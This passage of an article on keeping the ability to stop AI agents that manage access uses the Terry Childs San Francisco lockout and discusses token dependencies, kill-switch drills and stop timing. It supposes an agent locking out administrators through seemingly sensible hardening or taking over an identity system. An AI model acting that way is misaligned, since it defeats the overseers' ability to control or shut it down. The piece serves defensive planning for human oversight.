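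By 2008 that fallback no longer worked. Childs had disabled the feature on the devices in city departments. On the core devices, he kept the settings only in memory that loses its contents without power, so that restarting a device to get in would erase them. On 8 July he disabled the ports that engineers use as a last resort. The next day his managers told him he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords, and he gave them false ones.

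The network kept running for the next twelve days, but nobody could administer it. City staff and outside experts failed to get in. Staff found devices in locked filing cabinets that could have given Childs remote access, and disconnected them. They had to postpone maintenance on the building's power supply because a power cut might have wiped the network's settings. Police arrested Childs on 12 July, and he gave the mayor the passwords on 21 July.

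The city spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 worth of staff time. A court sentenced Childs to four years in prison and ordered him to pay almost $1.5 million. He testified that he had been protecting the network from careless managers, and several of his changes did have a security rationale. His supervisor had agreed to one of those changes.

An agent could cause the same lockout through a series of changes that each look like sensible hardening. The city's mistake was to rely on an untested fallback that Childs could switch off. Childs gave up the passwords after nine days in custody, but an organisation can't put that kind of pressure on an agent, so its other means of access have to work.

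### When stopping the agent causes the outage

San Francisco's network kept running because it needed no daily attention. If a company has handed its access work to an agent, its systems may not keep running once the agent is stopped. If applications use child tokens of the agent's Vault token, revoking the agent's token would also cut off the applications and their database logins. Applications should therefore have orphan tokens, which do not descend from the agent's, provided that the agent cannot use them.

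Other failures appear hours after the agent is stopped. Suppose an agent renews the periodic tokens of 40 services, each with a 24-hour period, whenever half the period is left. If staff stop the agent at 14:00, the first tokens expire no earlier than 02:00 and the last by 14:00 the next day. The company has 12 hours to hand the job to a simple renewal program. If staff don't know that the agent was renewing the tokens, they will find out when services start losing access during the night.

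Fear of such an outage could make staff hesitate, as the supervisor in San Francisco did. A company can reduce this fear by giving the agent roles that nothing else uses and keeping a list of the routine jobs that someone must take over.

### Official guidance and drills

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance published in May 2026 by six government agencies in five countries, recommends that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task, that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to logs, and that organisations test their plans for containing a compromised agent. It does not discuss break-glass accounts. It also advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most of an access administrator's work. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also calls for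 ways to halt agents used in cyber defence.

Microsoft recommends a drill for emergency accounts at least every 90 days, and again whenever IT staff change. Staff should check that they can sign in and do administrative work with the account, that using it triggers an alert, and that the list of authorised people is current. AWS tells customers to practise restoring a protected backup before they need to, and to check regularly that enough approvers are still active.

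Cloudflare held the largest publicly documented drill of this kind. After exercises with small teams, more than 200 staff practised using its emergency routes on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare gave no timings and did not report what went wrong, so the drill is evidence that a large company can rehearse such a procedure, but not of how well the procedure works. No organisation appears to have published an account of a drill in which staff stopped an agent that administers access. Such a drill would need to run without the systems the agent can change, including the company's chat, and last at least a day to reveal failures that appear late.

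### The cost in time

Fetching a key from a safe takes much longer than pressing a button in an ordinary console. At Parakhin's rate of 100 calls a second, an agent makes 12,000 calls in two minutes and 240,000 in forty. If a company used only its slowest and safest method of stopping an agent, simple mistakes that an ordinary stop would end quickly would do a lot of damage.

It makes more sense to try the fast method first and keep the separate channel for when it fails:

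average time to stop = fast time + chance that the fast method fails × slow time

If the fast method of stopping an agent takes two minutes and fails 5 percent of the time, and the slow method, which uses the separate channel, takes 40 minutes, then using the slow method only when the fast one fails gives an average of 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 minutes. The separate channel adds two minutes to the average, but without it the agent would keep running in 5 percent of cases. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the failure rate could be close to 100 percent for an agent that has taken over the identity system. Staff who suspect such a takeover should start both methods at once.

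A company can also require fewer people to stop an agent than to restart it. One on-call engineer could halt the agent, but restoring its access would take two or three people. Entra already works a little like this, since a sponsor can disable an agent but not re-enable it. A mistaken stop would cause some disruption, and a disgruntled engineer could abuse the power, but the company can recover from either more easily than from an agent that nobody was allowed to stop in time.
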